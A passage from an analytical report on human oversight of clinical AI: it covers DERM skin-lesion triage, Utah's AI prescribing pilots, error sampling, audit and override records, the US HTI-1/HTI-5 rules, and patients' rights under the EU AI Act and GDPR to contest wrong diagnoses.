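NICE advises the English health service on which treatments and devices to use. Its *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) allows DERM to be used for three years while the company gathers more evidence. Hospitals must monitor DERM's accuracy, and a clinician must review the results of people with black or brown skin, for whom there is little data. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* adds that patients should give informed consent beforehand, and suggests that a clinician at each new site do a "second read" of the results until staff are confident in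 how they use the system. NICE left its recommendations unchanged after a review in March 2026.

The guidance's figures allow a rough estimate of what a hospital loses by dropping the second read. About 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer, or 6,000 in every 100,000. Reviewers working for NICE estimated that a second read would raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%, which would cut missed cancers from 300 to 120. If DERM discharges 30% of patients, clinicians would have to check 30,000 discharges to find those 180 cancers, or about 167 discharges per cancer found.

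The extra appointments created by second reading are a larger burden than checking the photographs. At two trusts, second readers overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's proposed discharges. At that rate, they would send 12,000 to 15,000 people back into the urgent queue to find 180 cancers. Dermatology already had a backlog of 441,000 appointments in 2024, so some of the extra appointments would delay care for other patients.

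Skin Analytics reports higher performance from its own monitoring. The system finds about 98% of cancers, and 99.5% of its all-clears are correct, which apparently means about one in 200 people it clears has skin cancer.

The latest evaluation, *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable. It covers the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at a hospital trust in Greater Manchester, where a dermatologist checked every proposed discharge. Of 311 lesions that a dermatologist reviewed after DERM suggested a diagnosis, 80 went on to an in-person appointment. Four lesions that DERM had classified as benign were cancers: one squamous cell carcinoma, which can spread, and three basal cell carcinomas, which rarely do. The researchers conclude that it may be too early to remove human review.

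Four in 311 is one in 78, or about 1.3%, which is well above the company's rate. But with so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 3.3%, so the study does not contradict the company's figure. It could also have undercounted the misses, because nobody biopsied the 231 lesions that the reviewer agreed to discharge.

Earnshaw and colleagues also report that DERM's sensitivity was 95.3%, against 88.5% for dermatologists. This doesn't show that DERM would be safer alone, because the comparison covers only lesions that a dermatologist had found worrying enough to biopsy. The dermatologists' "misses" were therefore cancers that they had sent for testing under a different diagnosis.

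### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026 Utah approved a system that can also start treatment. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes the system, a Nolla Health service that prescribes acne medication. A physician approves each of the first 100 prescriptions, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. Only the first 100 patients are protected by an override. For the next 400, a physician can still correct each error, but possibly after the patient has started the medicine. After that, no physician will look at most patients' cases unless something prompts a review.

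The state has made liability a condition of the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which lasts 12 months, bars Nolla's terms of service from disclaiming or limiting its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's outputs. Patients who are physically harmed keep their other legal remedies. They still have to bring a claim and prove it, but a disclaimer in the terms of service can't defeat it. The family in the Alabama heart-screening case had no such protection from the developer's licence.

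The Utah Medical Licensing Board urged officials in April 2026 to suspend the state's earlier pilot, in which a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions (Hooper Lundy, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*). The board argued that every refill needs a clinician's reassessment, because patients may otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) replied that the system must pass complex cases to a physician, and that patients and pharmacists can always ask for one.

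That answers only part of the objection. A renewal can follow every rule and still continue a drug that a doctor would have replaced after talking with the patient. The patient has no reason to complain, and an auditor who checks the renewal against the rules will find nothing wrong.

Utah widened the programme further in October by approving three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026).

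### What can stand in for an override

All these systems have a narrow scope. DERM's exclusions include children, lesions under hair or tattoos, and lesions on the palms, soles or genitals, and about a quarter of the lesions in the urgent queue are ineligible. Nolla's system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Narrow limits keep a system from being used on cases its developer never tested, but they work only if staff or software recognise that a patient falls outside them.

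Withholding a result when an image is poor protects the patient. This happened for 4% of people in the eye trial and 17% of lesions in Manchester (208 of 1,230), so a hospital that adopts DERM still needs dermatologists to assess lesions without a result as well as positive ones. This safeguard does not protect patients when the software classifies a cancer in a clear photograph as benign.

A system can also let patients ask for a human. A third Utah pilot, also for renewals, hands the case to a clinician if the software detects pregnancy, suicidal thoughts or severe side effects, or if the patient asks, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Being able to ask helps patients who doubt the result, but a patient with a false all-clear has no reason to ask.

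An audit trail, a stored record of the inputs, the software version and the result, lets someone reconstruct an error later. It helps correct errors only if someone reads it, and reviewing a sample of records is one way to make sure that happens.

### How often a sample catches a rare error

If a share $p$ of results is wrong and a physician checks $n$ of them at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one error is

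$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians in the Doctronic pilot review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then about 10% at random. At the 10% rate, a service that issues 1,000 prescriptions a week would issue about 900 without a physician checking them.

| Prescriptions that are wrong | Wrong prescriptions a year | Chance that a week's sample includes one | Weeks until the chance reaches 95% |
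|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 520 | 63% | 3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 52 | 10% | 30 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 5 | 1% | 300 |

Weekly sampling finds common errors quickly. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 would probably be found within a year, but one that affects one in 10,000 could easily go unnoticed throughout a 12-month pilot. In every row, about 30 patients will have received a wrong prescription by the time the chance of finding the error reaches 95%. A 10% sample misses nine out of ten cases of an error however common it is, so a rarer error takes longer to find but does not affect more patients before it is found.

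These figures assume that the physician recognises every error she sees. If she recognises half, the waits double. Reviewing a fixed number of cases each week would also cover a shrinking share of patients as the service grew.

The problem remains even if physicians review all of the first 500 cases. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 has only a 39% chance of appearing among them. Even if physicians found nothing wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%, or six wrong prescriptions a week at this volume. The early stages are therefore a reasonable test for gross faults but weak evidence of safety at scale.

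A random sample should not be the only check. A health service could match the people DERM discharged against later cancer diagnoses, which would reveal cancers that a second reader would also have missed. This would take months or years, but it would cover every discharged patient who is later diagnosed, rather than a one-in-ten sample.

### A right to review where specialists are scarce

*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, August 2026) proposes a minimum standard for autonomous diagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa. No system should produce a clinical outcome that is "final and unreviewable". Under this standard, a patient or clinician must be able to have a human professional review the result before anyone acts on it. Health authorities would check that such a review is available before buying any system, however accurate. Patients should also be told, in their own language,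 that a computer made the assessment, and get a plain account of what it found.

Brown and Yamoah's examples are tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, eye and tuberculosis screening in Zambia, and symptom-checking chatbots in Ghana. Developers designed the X-ray software used in Tanzania for remote places with no trained reader or internet connection. Brown and Yamoah report that patients there aren't told that software read their X-ray and have no formal way to ask for a person to check it. A false all-clear then leaves the patient untreated and able to infect others.

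One objection to human review is that it defeats the purpose of a system that a clinic bought because it had no one to do the work. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* (Redrup Hill, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) reports on workshops with 31 developers, clinicians, patients and others, some of whom made a similar point about Britain. One said that "humans should not always stay in the loop" when a health system is over capacity. Another replied, in effect, that people must bear responsibility in safety-critical work because software has no judgement.

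The objection is very strong against a rule requiring a clinician to review *every* result. Suppose a district X-rays 10,000 people a year, 500 of whom have tuberculosis, and its only qualified reader has time for 500 images. Software with 90% sensitivity would find 450 cases. If the reader had to approve each result, the programme could serve only 500 people and would find at most about 25 cases.

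Review on request takes far fewer readings. If 2% of people asked for it, the reader would spend 200 of her 500 readings on them and have 300 left for unreadable images and a sample of the all-clears. She would find few of the missed cases this way. If the software's specificity were 80%, spending all 300 readings on all-clears would turn up about two of the 50. But she could help people with a particular reason for doubt, and she might notice if the software began to fail. Many false alarms wouldn't need her review, since a laboratory can test sputum for the bacteria.

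Brown and Yamoah sometimes write as if every result needed a human check, but their principle requires only that one be available. That requirement withstands the objection with one change: a clinic should go ahead with follow-up tests while a review is pending, because waiting before taking any action could delay testing for someone with an infectious disease. A patient who receives an all-clear loses little by waiting for the review.

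The objection that nobody is available to review the result is weaker in England, where dermatologists are scarce but available. Skin Analytics charges £17 for a second read by one of its own dermatologists. Checking the 30,000 discharges in the earlier example would cost £510,000, or about £2,800 for each extra cancer found, not counting the additional appointments. A health service can reasonably debate whether that is good value.

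A clinic with no specialist would need a remote reader, a reliable connection and someone to explain the offer to patients. Brown and Yamoah leave open whether poorly resourced clinics could provide these and call for research on the question.

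## The records a challenge depends on

Anyone who reviews a result after it has taken effect, whether a remote reader in Zambia or a court in Germany, has to work from records. A *system record* describes the software's purpose, training data, test results and known limits. An *event record* gives the software version, input, output, threshold and time for one use on one patient. A *response record* describes who saw the output, what they thought before seeing it, whether they overrode it and why.

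The developer writes the system record, and the software can generate the event record automatically. The response record exists only if the hospital decides to collect it.

### One missed cancer

Suppose a 61-year-old man has a chest X-ray for a cough on 4 March 2025. Software marks nothing, a radiologist reports the image as clear, and eleven months later a scan shows lung cancer. A full record might look like this:

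| Field | Entry | Question that stays open without it |
|---|---|---|
| **System** | | |
| Intended use | Adults, standing chest X-rays | Should the hospital have used the software on him at all? |
| Test results | Finds 85% of nodules over 10 mm and 55% of smaller ones | How surprising is a miss like this one? |
| **Event** | | |
| Version | 3.2, in use since June 2024 | Did a recent update cause the miss? |
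| Input | Image number and digital fingerprint | Did the software analyse his image, and is the stored file the same one? |
| Output | Score 0.31, no mark | Was the score far below the threshold or just under it? |
| Threshold | 0.40 (0.30 until January 2025) | Would the old setting have flagged him? |
| Who set it | The hospital's imaging committee | Who must answer for the setting? |
| **Response** | | |
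| Reader and times | Dr A opened the image at 10:14:05 and signed at 10:14:46 | Did anyone read it, and for how long? |
| First impression | 10:14:31, "possible shadow, right upper lobe" | Had she noticed anything on her own? |
| Software result shown | 10:14:32 | Could the software have influenced her? |
| Final report and reason | "Clear"; "software negative" | Why did she change her mind? |
| Later outcome | 9 February 2026, cancer in the right upper lobe | Was the result wrong? |

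According to the full record, the radiologist noticed the shadow but dropped it within 14 seconds of seeing the software's result. The software would have flagged the man under the lower threshold the hospital used two months earlier. Its version had not changed, so an update did not cause the miss. With only the final report and the outcome, this would look like a faint cancer that the software and a careful radiologist both missed.

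The event records also help other patients. The hospital can list everyone whose X-ray has scored between 0.30 and 0.40 since January and have someone reread those images. Without stored scores, it would have to reread every X-ray the software had cleared.

Even with the record, radiologists who don't know the outcome would have to read the image afresh, mixed in with others, to judge whether a careful reader should have acted on the shadow. The record also can't show whether an earlier diagnosis would have changed the man's prospects.

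### The American rule on system records

The US briefly required system records for many of the predictive tools in its hospitals. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, certifies the software that holds patients' records. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. According to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*, 78% of office-based doctors and more than 96% of hospitals use certified software.

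In January 2024, ONC published the HTI-1 rule, which set new requirements for predictive tools (ONC, 2024). DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) explains that its definition of these tools covered any technology, whatever its risk, that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification or recommendation.

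From January 2025, developers of certified health record software had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog essay, lists these attributes, which included who built and funded the tool, the intended patients, the known risks, the training data, the test results and the monitoring plan. The software had to give users access to a plain-language description, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). Developers also had to manage the tools' risks. These requirements did not cover a mammography program that a hospital bought separately from another company.

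ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to tell managers and developers, "show me the source attributes!" A year later, ONC proposed to abolish these attributes. It finalised the change on 26 October 2026 in a rule called HTI-5, which takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule also ends the duties to manage risk and to keep the attributes up to date.

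### Does anyone read them?

ONC gave its reasons in the proposal (Federal Register, 2025). Developers had told it that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the attributes during care. ONC knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened one, or that the requirement had led any hospital to drop a poor algorithm. ONC had forecast in HTI-1 that better sepsis prediction alone would save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it now concluded that such benefits were not appearing. Developers also complained that the requirements applied to them but not to other technology companies selling similar AI. The president had also revoked the executive order on AI safety that ONC had cited in support of HTI-1, and a new order called for removing barriers to AI.

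The claim about clinicians is plausible, since a radiologist with 12 seconds per X-ray won't read 31 fields about the software, but it came from developers who bore the cost of the rule. The lack of public evidence is also weak evidence, because the attributes had been available for less than a year and hospitals had little reason to publish how often staff opened them.

The main reply is that hospital purchasing committees are more important readers than bedside clinicians. A committee deciding whether to buy a tool has weeks to read about it, and one careful reading can protect thousands of patients. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a governance handbook for academic medical centres, treats the attributes as a required item when a hospital reviews a new tool. This shows how a committee could use them, but not that any committee has caught a bad tool that way.

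For example, Epic's first sepsis model dated the onset of sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened. A committee that read this could have asked whether the alert would ever tell doctors anything new.

Most people who commented on the proposal opposed removing the attributes, according to Nonalgorithmic, and some made this argument about committees. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the disclosures to a nutrition label. An association of medical practices warned that its members could face more evaluation work and more liability, according to Healthcare Innovation's *What Clinical Groups Told HHS They Need to Accelerate AI Adoption*. ONC kept its plan to remove the attributes but dropped some of its other proposed cuts. It had proposed to cut 34 of its 60 certification criteria, Healthcare Dive reported, but cut 14, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification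 criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026).

According to Nonalgorithmic's summary of the final rule, ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but said that clinicians rarely opened the documents, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and federal non-discrimination rules. The FDA argument is only partly convincing, because some decision-support software falls outside device rules and the FDA's guidance recommending similar disclosures for such software is non-binding.

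Hospitals can still demand the 31 attributes in their purchase contracts, and Nonalgorithmic advises them to request them again at every update. A large hospital group can insist on this more easily than a practice with four doctors.

Before the final rule, The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) proposed keeping the disclosures but making them machine-readable, numbering each version and letting hospitals, insurers and accreditors retrieve them automatically. This is a better response to unread documents than abolishing them. Software could compare the attributes after each update and alert the committee if, for example, sensitivity for small nodules had fallen. Version numbers also matter for a patient's challenge, because the man with the missed cancer needs the test results for the version that scored his X-ray, which may no longer be the one on sale when he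 complains.

### Logs under the EU's AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act also requires developers to build high-risk systems that automatically log events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Developers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Like the other high-risk rules, these duties will not apply to AI medical devices until August 2028.

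Six months is too short for many diagnostic errors. The man in the example learned of his cancer after eleven months, so a hospital that kept logs for the minimum period would have deleted his five months earlier. In breast screening, a missed cancer may take two years or more to appear. A hospital could hardly defend keeping breast screening logs for only six months, but the Act initially leaves the choice to the hospital and the developer. The developer must keep its technical documentation, which is a system record, for ten years after the product goes on the market.

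Other laws may fill part of this gap. Germany requires doctors to keep patients' records for ten years after treatment, although a software log may not count as part of those records. The new Product Liability Directive lets courts order a developer to disclose evidence, but only evidence the developer still has.

The Act also specifies little about what a diagnostic log must contain. For remote biometric identification, it sets a minimum that includes the time of each use, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. It sets no such minimum for a cancer detector, whose log could arguably comply without containing the threshold or the name of the radiologist who saw the result.

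### A common format for event logs

A hospital with nine AI tools may have nine log formats, or no logs it can read. In 2025 Ayush Noori and colleagues proposed a common format called MedLog, modelled on the simple standard that computer systems have long used to log events. Each run of a clinical AI model creates a record with nine fields: a header, the model, the user, the target (usually a patient), the inputs, the intermediate products, the outputs, the outcomes and any feedback.

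MedLog puts event and response records in one place, and its model field can point to a system record. It also covers negative results, so patients the software missed would have an event record.

The log needs little storage. A sepsis model that scores 400 inpatients every 15 minutes produces 38,400 scores a day, or about 14 million a year. At one kilobyte each, a year's scores would take up 14 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Images take far more space, but the log can point to the copies in the hospital's archive.

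Noori and colleagues would also let hospitals reduce the burden by logging only a sample of events, chosen according to risk. A sample is enough to estimate an error rate for monitoring, but a patient contesting a result needs a record of their own case. If a hospital logs 10% of its chest X-rays at random, about nine in ten patients who later complain will have no event record. A hospital that needs to save effort would do better to log a few fields for every patient (version, score, threshold, time and user) and keep fuller detail for a sample.

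### Capturing an override

An override is useful evidence only if the record preserves what the software proposed as well as what the clinician decided. In Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted prior authorisation, for example, software helps to decide whether Medicare will pay for a treatment. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the software approved 62% of requests, and that human review raised the figure to 84%. Reviewers therefore approved more than half of the requests that the software had not. A record of only the final decisions would have shown the 84% approval rate but not the software's errors.

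*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the company Altitude, describes a complete override record as containing the patient's condition at the time, the recommendation, the clinician's response (accept, modify or reject), the action taken, the clinician's identity, the payment contract and the patient's later outcome. Its examples concern the treatment of long-term illness, but most of the fields also suit diagnosis.

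The clinician would have to type little of this because the software already has the patient's data, its own output, the time and the user. The clinician needs one click to accept, modify or reject the output, and another to choose a reason from a short list. The hospital can add the outcome months later by matching the case number to biopsy results, later scans and cancer registries.

HTI-1 had a similar requirement, but it covered tools that give advice based on guidelines or other cited evidence, not predictive models. According to HIMSS, certified software had to be able to export feedback on this advice, including the intervention, the action taken, the user, the date and the location. ONC's HTI-5 proposal kept the requirement.

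The reasons for an override determine what should change. Singh and colleagues distinguish five:

| Reason | Their example | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient says he isn't taking a medicine that is on his chart | The information the system receives |
| Judgement | An experienced doctor withholds a heart-failure drug because the patient's potassium is high | The recommendation |
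| Workflow | There is no time to discuss it at this visit | Nothing in the model |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The system's knowledge of local rules |
| Capability | A nurse practitioner has never started this drug and refers the patient instead | Support for the clinician |

A short menu could cover the first four. Few people would tick a box labelled "I don't know how to do this", especially if their manager might read it. Singh and colleagues accept that clinicians don't label their overrides this way, and they would infer the reason from patterns across many decisions. Comparing the menu answers with the inferred reasons could reveal errors in either. If one reader always ticks "judgement" but almost never overrides the software on the kinds of scan she knows best, her overrides may come from a lack of confidence.

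### Learning from mistaken overrides

Developers can use overrides as training data to reduce the errors that clinicians correct, but the system may also learn the clinicians' mistakes. In the ear-disease study, clinicians who rejected the AI's diagnosis were right in only 33 of 104 cases. If a developer had retrained the software on those rejections as if they were corrections, 71 of the 104 answers would have been wrong.

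Singh and colleagues call one version of this problem "suppression bias". Suppose 35 of 50 doctors reject a sound recommendation because they have never carried it out. A system that counts every response equally will treat the recommendation as bad and stop making it, and patients will lose a useful treatment without anyone deciding to withdraw it.

Their remedy is to give more weight to skilled clinicians. Let $\kappa$ be a clinician's skill at this kind of decision, from 0 to 1, and let $R$ be the value of an action for the patient. The chance that a clinician prefers her own action $a$ to the recommendation $r$ is modelled as

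$$P(a \text{ over } r) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,[R(a)-R(r)]}}, \qquad \beta = \beta_0 + \beta_1\kappa.$$

A clinician with a high $\beta$ nearly always picks the better action, while one with a $\beta$ near zero chooses almost at random, so her choice reveals little. When the system infers values from the choices, it is in effect taking a vote weighted by each clinician's $\beta$. Suppose $\beta_0 = 0$ and $\beta_1 = 4$, and the 15 doctors who accept the recommendation have a skill of 1 while the 35 who reject it have a skill of 0.1. The vote is then $15 \times 4 = 60$ in favour and $35 \times 0.4 = 14$ against, so the recommendation survives.

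This works only if the system has an accurate measure of each clinician's skill. If it measured skill by how often clinicians agreed with it, anyone who kept overruling it would lose influence, and the system would learn least from those who had noticed a real fault. Skill scores need a source outside the system, such as test cases with known answers, and seniority isn't enough. Even the proposal's own example of sound judgement, withholding an SGLT2 inhibitor because of high potassium, is doubtful. High potassium is not a standard reason to withhold these drugs, which tend to lower the risk of it.

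Outcomes are a better guide than opinions, and diagnosis has an advantage because a biopsy can show whether the clinician or the AI was right. But the clinician's decision affects which patients have a biopsy. If she dismisses a flag, the patient may have no further tests, and the record will contain no outcome to check her decision against. To correct for this, the hospital would have to follow up a sample of patients whose flags were dismissed.

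In Singh and colleagues' framework, the right action also depends on the payment contract. That may make sense for choosing between a referral and treatment by the family doctor, but the contract has no bearing on whether a patient has cancer. They say tests of the framework are under way. For now, a hospital can safely use overrides to choose which cases to investigate, but a developer that wants to train on them should first establish the correct diagnosis.

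### Workload, defensive notes and privacy

Even one click takes time. If a radiologist with two hours for 600 X-rays spends two seconds per image recording her response, she loses 20 minutes, a sixth of her reading time. If she records only disagreements, and these occur in 5% of cases and take five seconds each, she loses two and a half minutes. But then the lack of a response on the other 570 images might mean either that she agreed or that she barely looked. Automatically logging when she opens and signs each image would help to distinguish the two without any clicks.

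Asking readers for a first impression adds time, so a hospital could do it only for a random sample of images. The hospital would learn how often the software changes readers' minds, but most patients' records would lack the first impression, the field that mattered most in the missed-cancer example.

Keeping records can also change what clinicians write. A radiologist who fears that an override could be used as evidence against her may paste the same sentence about "careful review" into every report. She might also enter "possible shadow" as her first impression of every image, which would protect her but make the first-impression field useless.

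Separating facts from reflection can reduce this. The software's output, the times and the final decision would stay in the patient's record, while staff would discuss why things went wrong in a confidential safety review. In the US, a 2005 patient safety law protects some of these reviews from use in court but does not protect the original medical record. The drawback is that patients may not learn why the clinician overrode the software, which is often what they most want to know. A reason chosen from a menu at the time should therefore count as a fact and stay in the record.

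Complete records can also protect clinicians. If the logs show that a radiologist spent 12 seconds on each image all morning, that is evidence against the hospital's schedule more than against the radiologist. The hospital therefore has a motive to keep poor records, just as a developer has little reason to preserve evidence of a faulty update. A legal minimum retention period is useful partly because the organisations that hold the logs may have the most to lose from them.

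Finally, logs create privacy risks. A log that copied every input would give thieves a second store of scans, diagnoses and medication records to steal. A hospital can avoid most of this copying by logging a link to the original image and the image's fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A shared monitoring service could work with scores, versions and outcomes, while only the hospital kept the key that links them to names. Logs also affect staff privacy, because managers can use reading times to rank employees by speed. A hospital could show managers only department-wide figures and open an individual employee's log only to investigate a particular patient's result.

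## What a patient can do about a wrong result

Logs help a patient only if someone asks to see them. Suppose the 61-year-old man whose chest X-ray looked clear to both the software and the radiologist lives in an EU country. Eleven months later he has lung cancer, and he wonders whether the X-ray already showed it. To contest the result, he has to complete several steps, and he can get stuck at any of them: learning that software was involved, getting an explanation, having someone look at the X-ray again, getting his record corrected, complaining, and perhaps claiming compensation.

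### Finding out about the software

The patient's family doctor received a report that said the X-ray was clear and didn't mention software. The patient won't ask for a software score he doesn't know exists, so his challenge may end there.

Ethicists disagree about whether the hospital should have told him. Some think that silence "may amount to a form of deceit". Hatherley (2024) quotes and rejects this view in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning…*. The paper answers four arguments for a duty to disclose the use of software that advises a clinician and doesn't change after launch.

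| Argument for disclosure | Hatherley's reply |
|---|---|
| The software may be biased or unreliable, so patients should choose whether to accept the risk | The hospital should fix the software or not use it. Asking patients to accept the risk moves responsibility onto them, and doctors don't disclose their own biases |
| Patients have a right to refuse AI because they may have rational concerns about its effect on society | Patients could then refuse anything that raises such concerns, and hospitals would need a second set of equipment without AI |
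| Many patients would change their decision if they knew | In a homophobic society many would do so on learning that their doctor was gay, and that creates no duty to tell them |
| Software can contain values the patient doesn't share, such as preferring a longer life to a more comfortable one | So can textbooks. A doctor who knows about these values can still discuss the options with the patient |

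These replies are fairly convincing against a duty to ask permission before every use. They are weaker against a duty to tell patients that software contributed to a result, because none of the four arguments concerns a patient who already has a wrong result and needs to know what to challenge. The comparison with textbooks also fails, because a textbook contains no judgement about this man, whereas the software gave his X-ray a score that the hospital can look up. The hospital could disclose the software's use in one line of the report, such as "chest software version 3.2, no finding", without taking any time from his appointment.

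Hatherley also warns that hospitals could use disclosure as an excuse, arguing that a patient who knew about the software had accepted its mistakes. Legislators could prevent this by stating that patients don't waive any claim by being notified.

Some US states already require disclosure. Wisedocs' *Texas SB 1188 Raises the Bar on AI in Healthcare* describes a Texas law that requires professionals to tell patients when they use AI and to review its output. A second Texas law, in force since January 2026, sets the date of treatment as the deadline for disclosure, except in emergencies. California's AB 3030 is narrower. It requires clinical messages that generative AI writes to patients to carry a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. The man's X-ray would call for disclosure in Texas but not under AB 3030. None of these laws gives him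 a right to have the X-ray read again, and if a hospital puts the notice among its admission forms, he may not remember it a year later.

### Getting an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives individuals a right to an explanation, under three conditions:

1. A deployer made a decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act (systems for critical infrastructure don't count).
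2. The decision has legal effects on the person, or affects them in a similarly significant way.
3. The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The deployer must then give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

The first condition excludes most diagnostic software. The Act treats a system as high-risk either because of the kind of product it is, such as a medical device that needs outside assessment, or because Annex III lists its use. Annex III lists some healthcare uses, but not general diagnosis.

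| Use | Route into the high-risk class | Does Article 86 reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading mammograms, chest X-rays or skin photographs | Medical device | No |
| Warning of sepsis on a ward | Medical device | Probably not |
| Ranking patients by urgency in an emergency department | Annex III, and perhaps also a medical device | Yes |
| Deciding which emergency calls get an ambulance first | Annex III | Yes |
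| Deciding for a public authority who is eligible for a health service | Annex III | Yes |

So Article 86 gives the man nothing. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right not to be subject to…* (Van Kolfschooten, 2024) says the article explicitly excludes AI medical devices, while *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) treats the Act as a legal basis for explanations of AI-driven medical recommendations in general. Van Kolfschooten is right about ordinary diagnostic software, but the limit comes from the article's reference to Annex III, not from an express exclusion of devices. Emergency triage software should therefore be covered even if it is also a device. The high-risk rules for Annex III uses don't apply until December 2027, so the right will probably have little effect before then.

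The man has a better option under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people obtain the data an organisation holds about them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that patients can get a first copy of their medical records free and without giving a reason. The software's score of 0.31 is data about him, so he can ask for it. The hospital may argue that its threshold of 0.40 is not data about him, and without the threshold he can't tell how close the software came to flagging him.

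He may not understand the information he gets, either. Ankolekar reports that between 22% and 58% of EU citizens have difficulty finding, understanding or using health information, and that extra technical detail tends to make patients defer to their doctor. An explanation should instead cover what the system recommended, its confidence, its relevant weaknesses and the alternatives. The man would learn little from a heatmap, but more from being told that the software misses 45% of nodules under 10 mm.

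### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Decisions that use health data also need suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

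An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law instead, that law must provide the safeguards.

The man's main difficulty is that Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and a radiologist signed his report. But a signature alone does not take a decision outside Article 22. Van Kolfschooten explains that, according to European data protection authorities, the human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the competence and authority to change the decision.

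The Court of Justice broadened the article's scope in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored how likely people were to repay a loan, and banks used the score to decide whether to lend. The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. Banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was low.

The man could argue that his radiologist drew strongly on the software too, since the log shows that she dropped a suspected shadow within 14 seconds of seeing its result. But one log entry doesn't show that radiologists at his hospital nearly always follow the software. He would need their override rates, which he has no obvious way to get. The German radiologists who rejected more than half of their mammography alerts did not treat those alerts as decisive. Van Kolfschooten thinks the ruling makes a broad reading possible in medicine,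 but expects that courts will have to examine the clinician's role case by case.

Article 22 applies much more clearly when an autonomous system sends a patient home. Ankolekar describes a paradox in which the human oversight meant to protect patients can weaken their legal claim. A patient may have a right to human intervention if software alone cleared them, but may not if a radiologist glanced at the image for a few seconds.

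Even a patient with a clear right may have to wait, because the GDPR gives an organisation a month to respond to a request and up to two more if the request is complex. That delay may be tolerable for a slow-growing skin lesion, but it is far too long for sepsis.

### The argument for a second opinion

The law therefore leaves the man without a clear right to another reading. Ploug and Holm think he should have one. Their argument for a right to a second opinion on AI diagnosis has five premises:

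1. People have a right to protect themselves effectively against harm.
2. AI will inevitably harm some people through inaccurate or biased decisions.
3. Informed consent and a right to refuse AI protect people less effectively than a second opinion would.
4. A second opinion is an effective protection against some of this harm.
5. There are no compelling reasons against the right.

The third premise is based on what patients lose by refusing AI diagnosis. A woman who keeps software away from her mammogram avoids its errors but also loses its help, and that loss grows as the software improves. A second opinion lets her keep the benefit and check the result. Ploug and Holm want the health service to be required to arrange the second opinion, rather than just allow patients to look for another doctor.

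They limit the right to AI for several reasons. A doctor who is asked to think again may notice her mistake, but an unchanged model gives the same output for the same image. (A chatbot may vary its answer, but the test in which "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy suggests that a varied answer is no substitute for reconsideration.) Doctors can also give reasons suited to the individual patient. And because of automation bias, a doctor's agreement with the software may not be an independent check.

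These reasons show that patients need a different kind of review when AI is involved, but they don't justify limiting the right to a review to those cases. A tumour that a radiologist misses unaided harms the patient just as much. Ploug and Holm require a right to contest AI decisions to follow from a more general right to contest medical decisions, and the same reasoning seems to apply here.

The fourth premise is weakest for false all-clears, since patients who get good news rarely ask for another reading. The man's one reason to ask would have been a cough that didn't go away. A hospital could use the result letter to offer a second reading of the X-ray to, for example, anyone whose cough lasts another three weeks.

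#### Cost and scarce specialists

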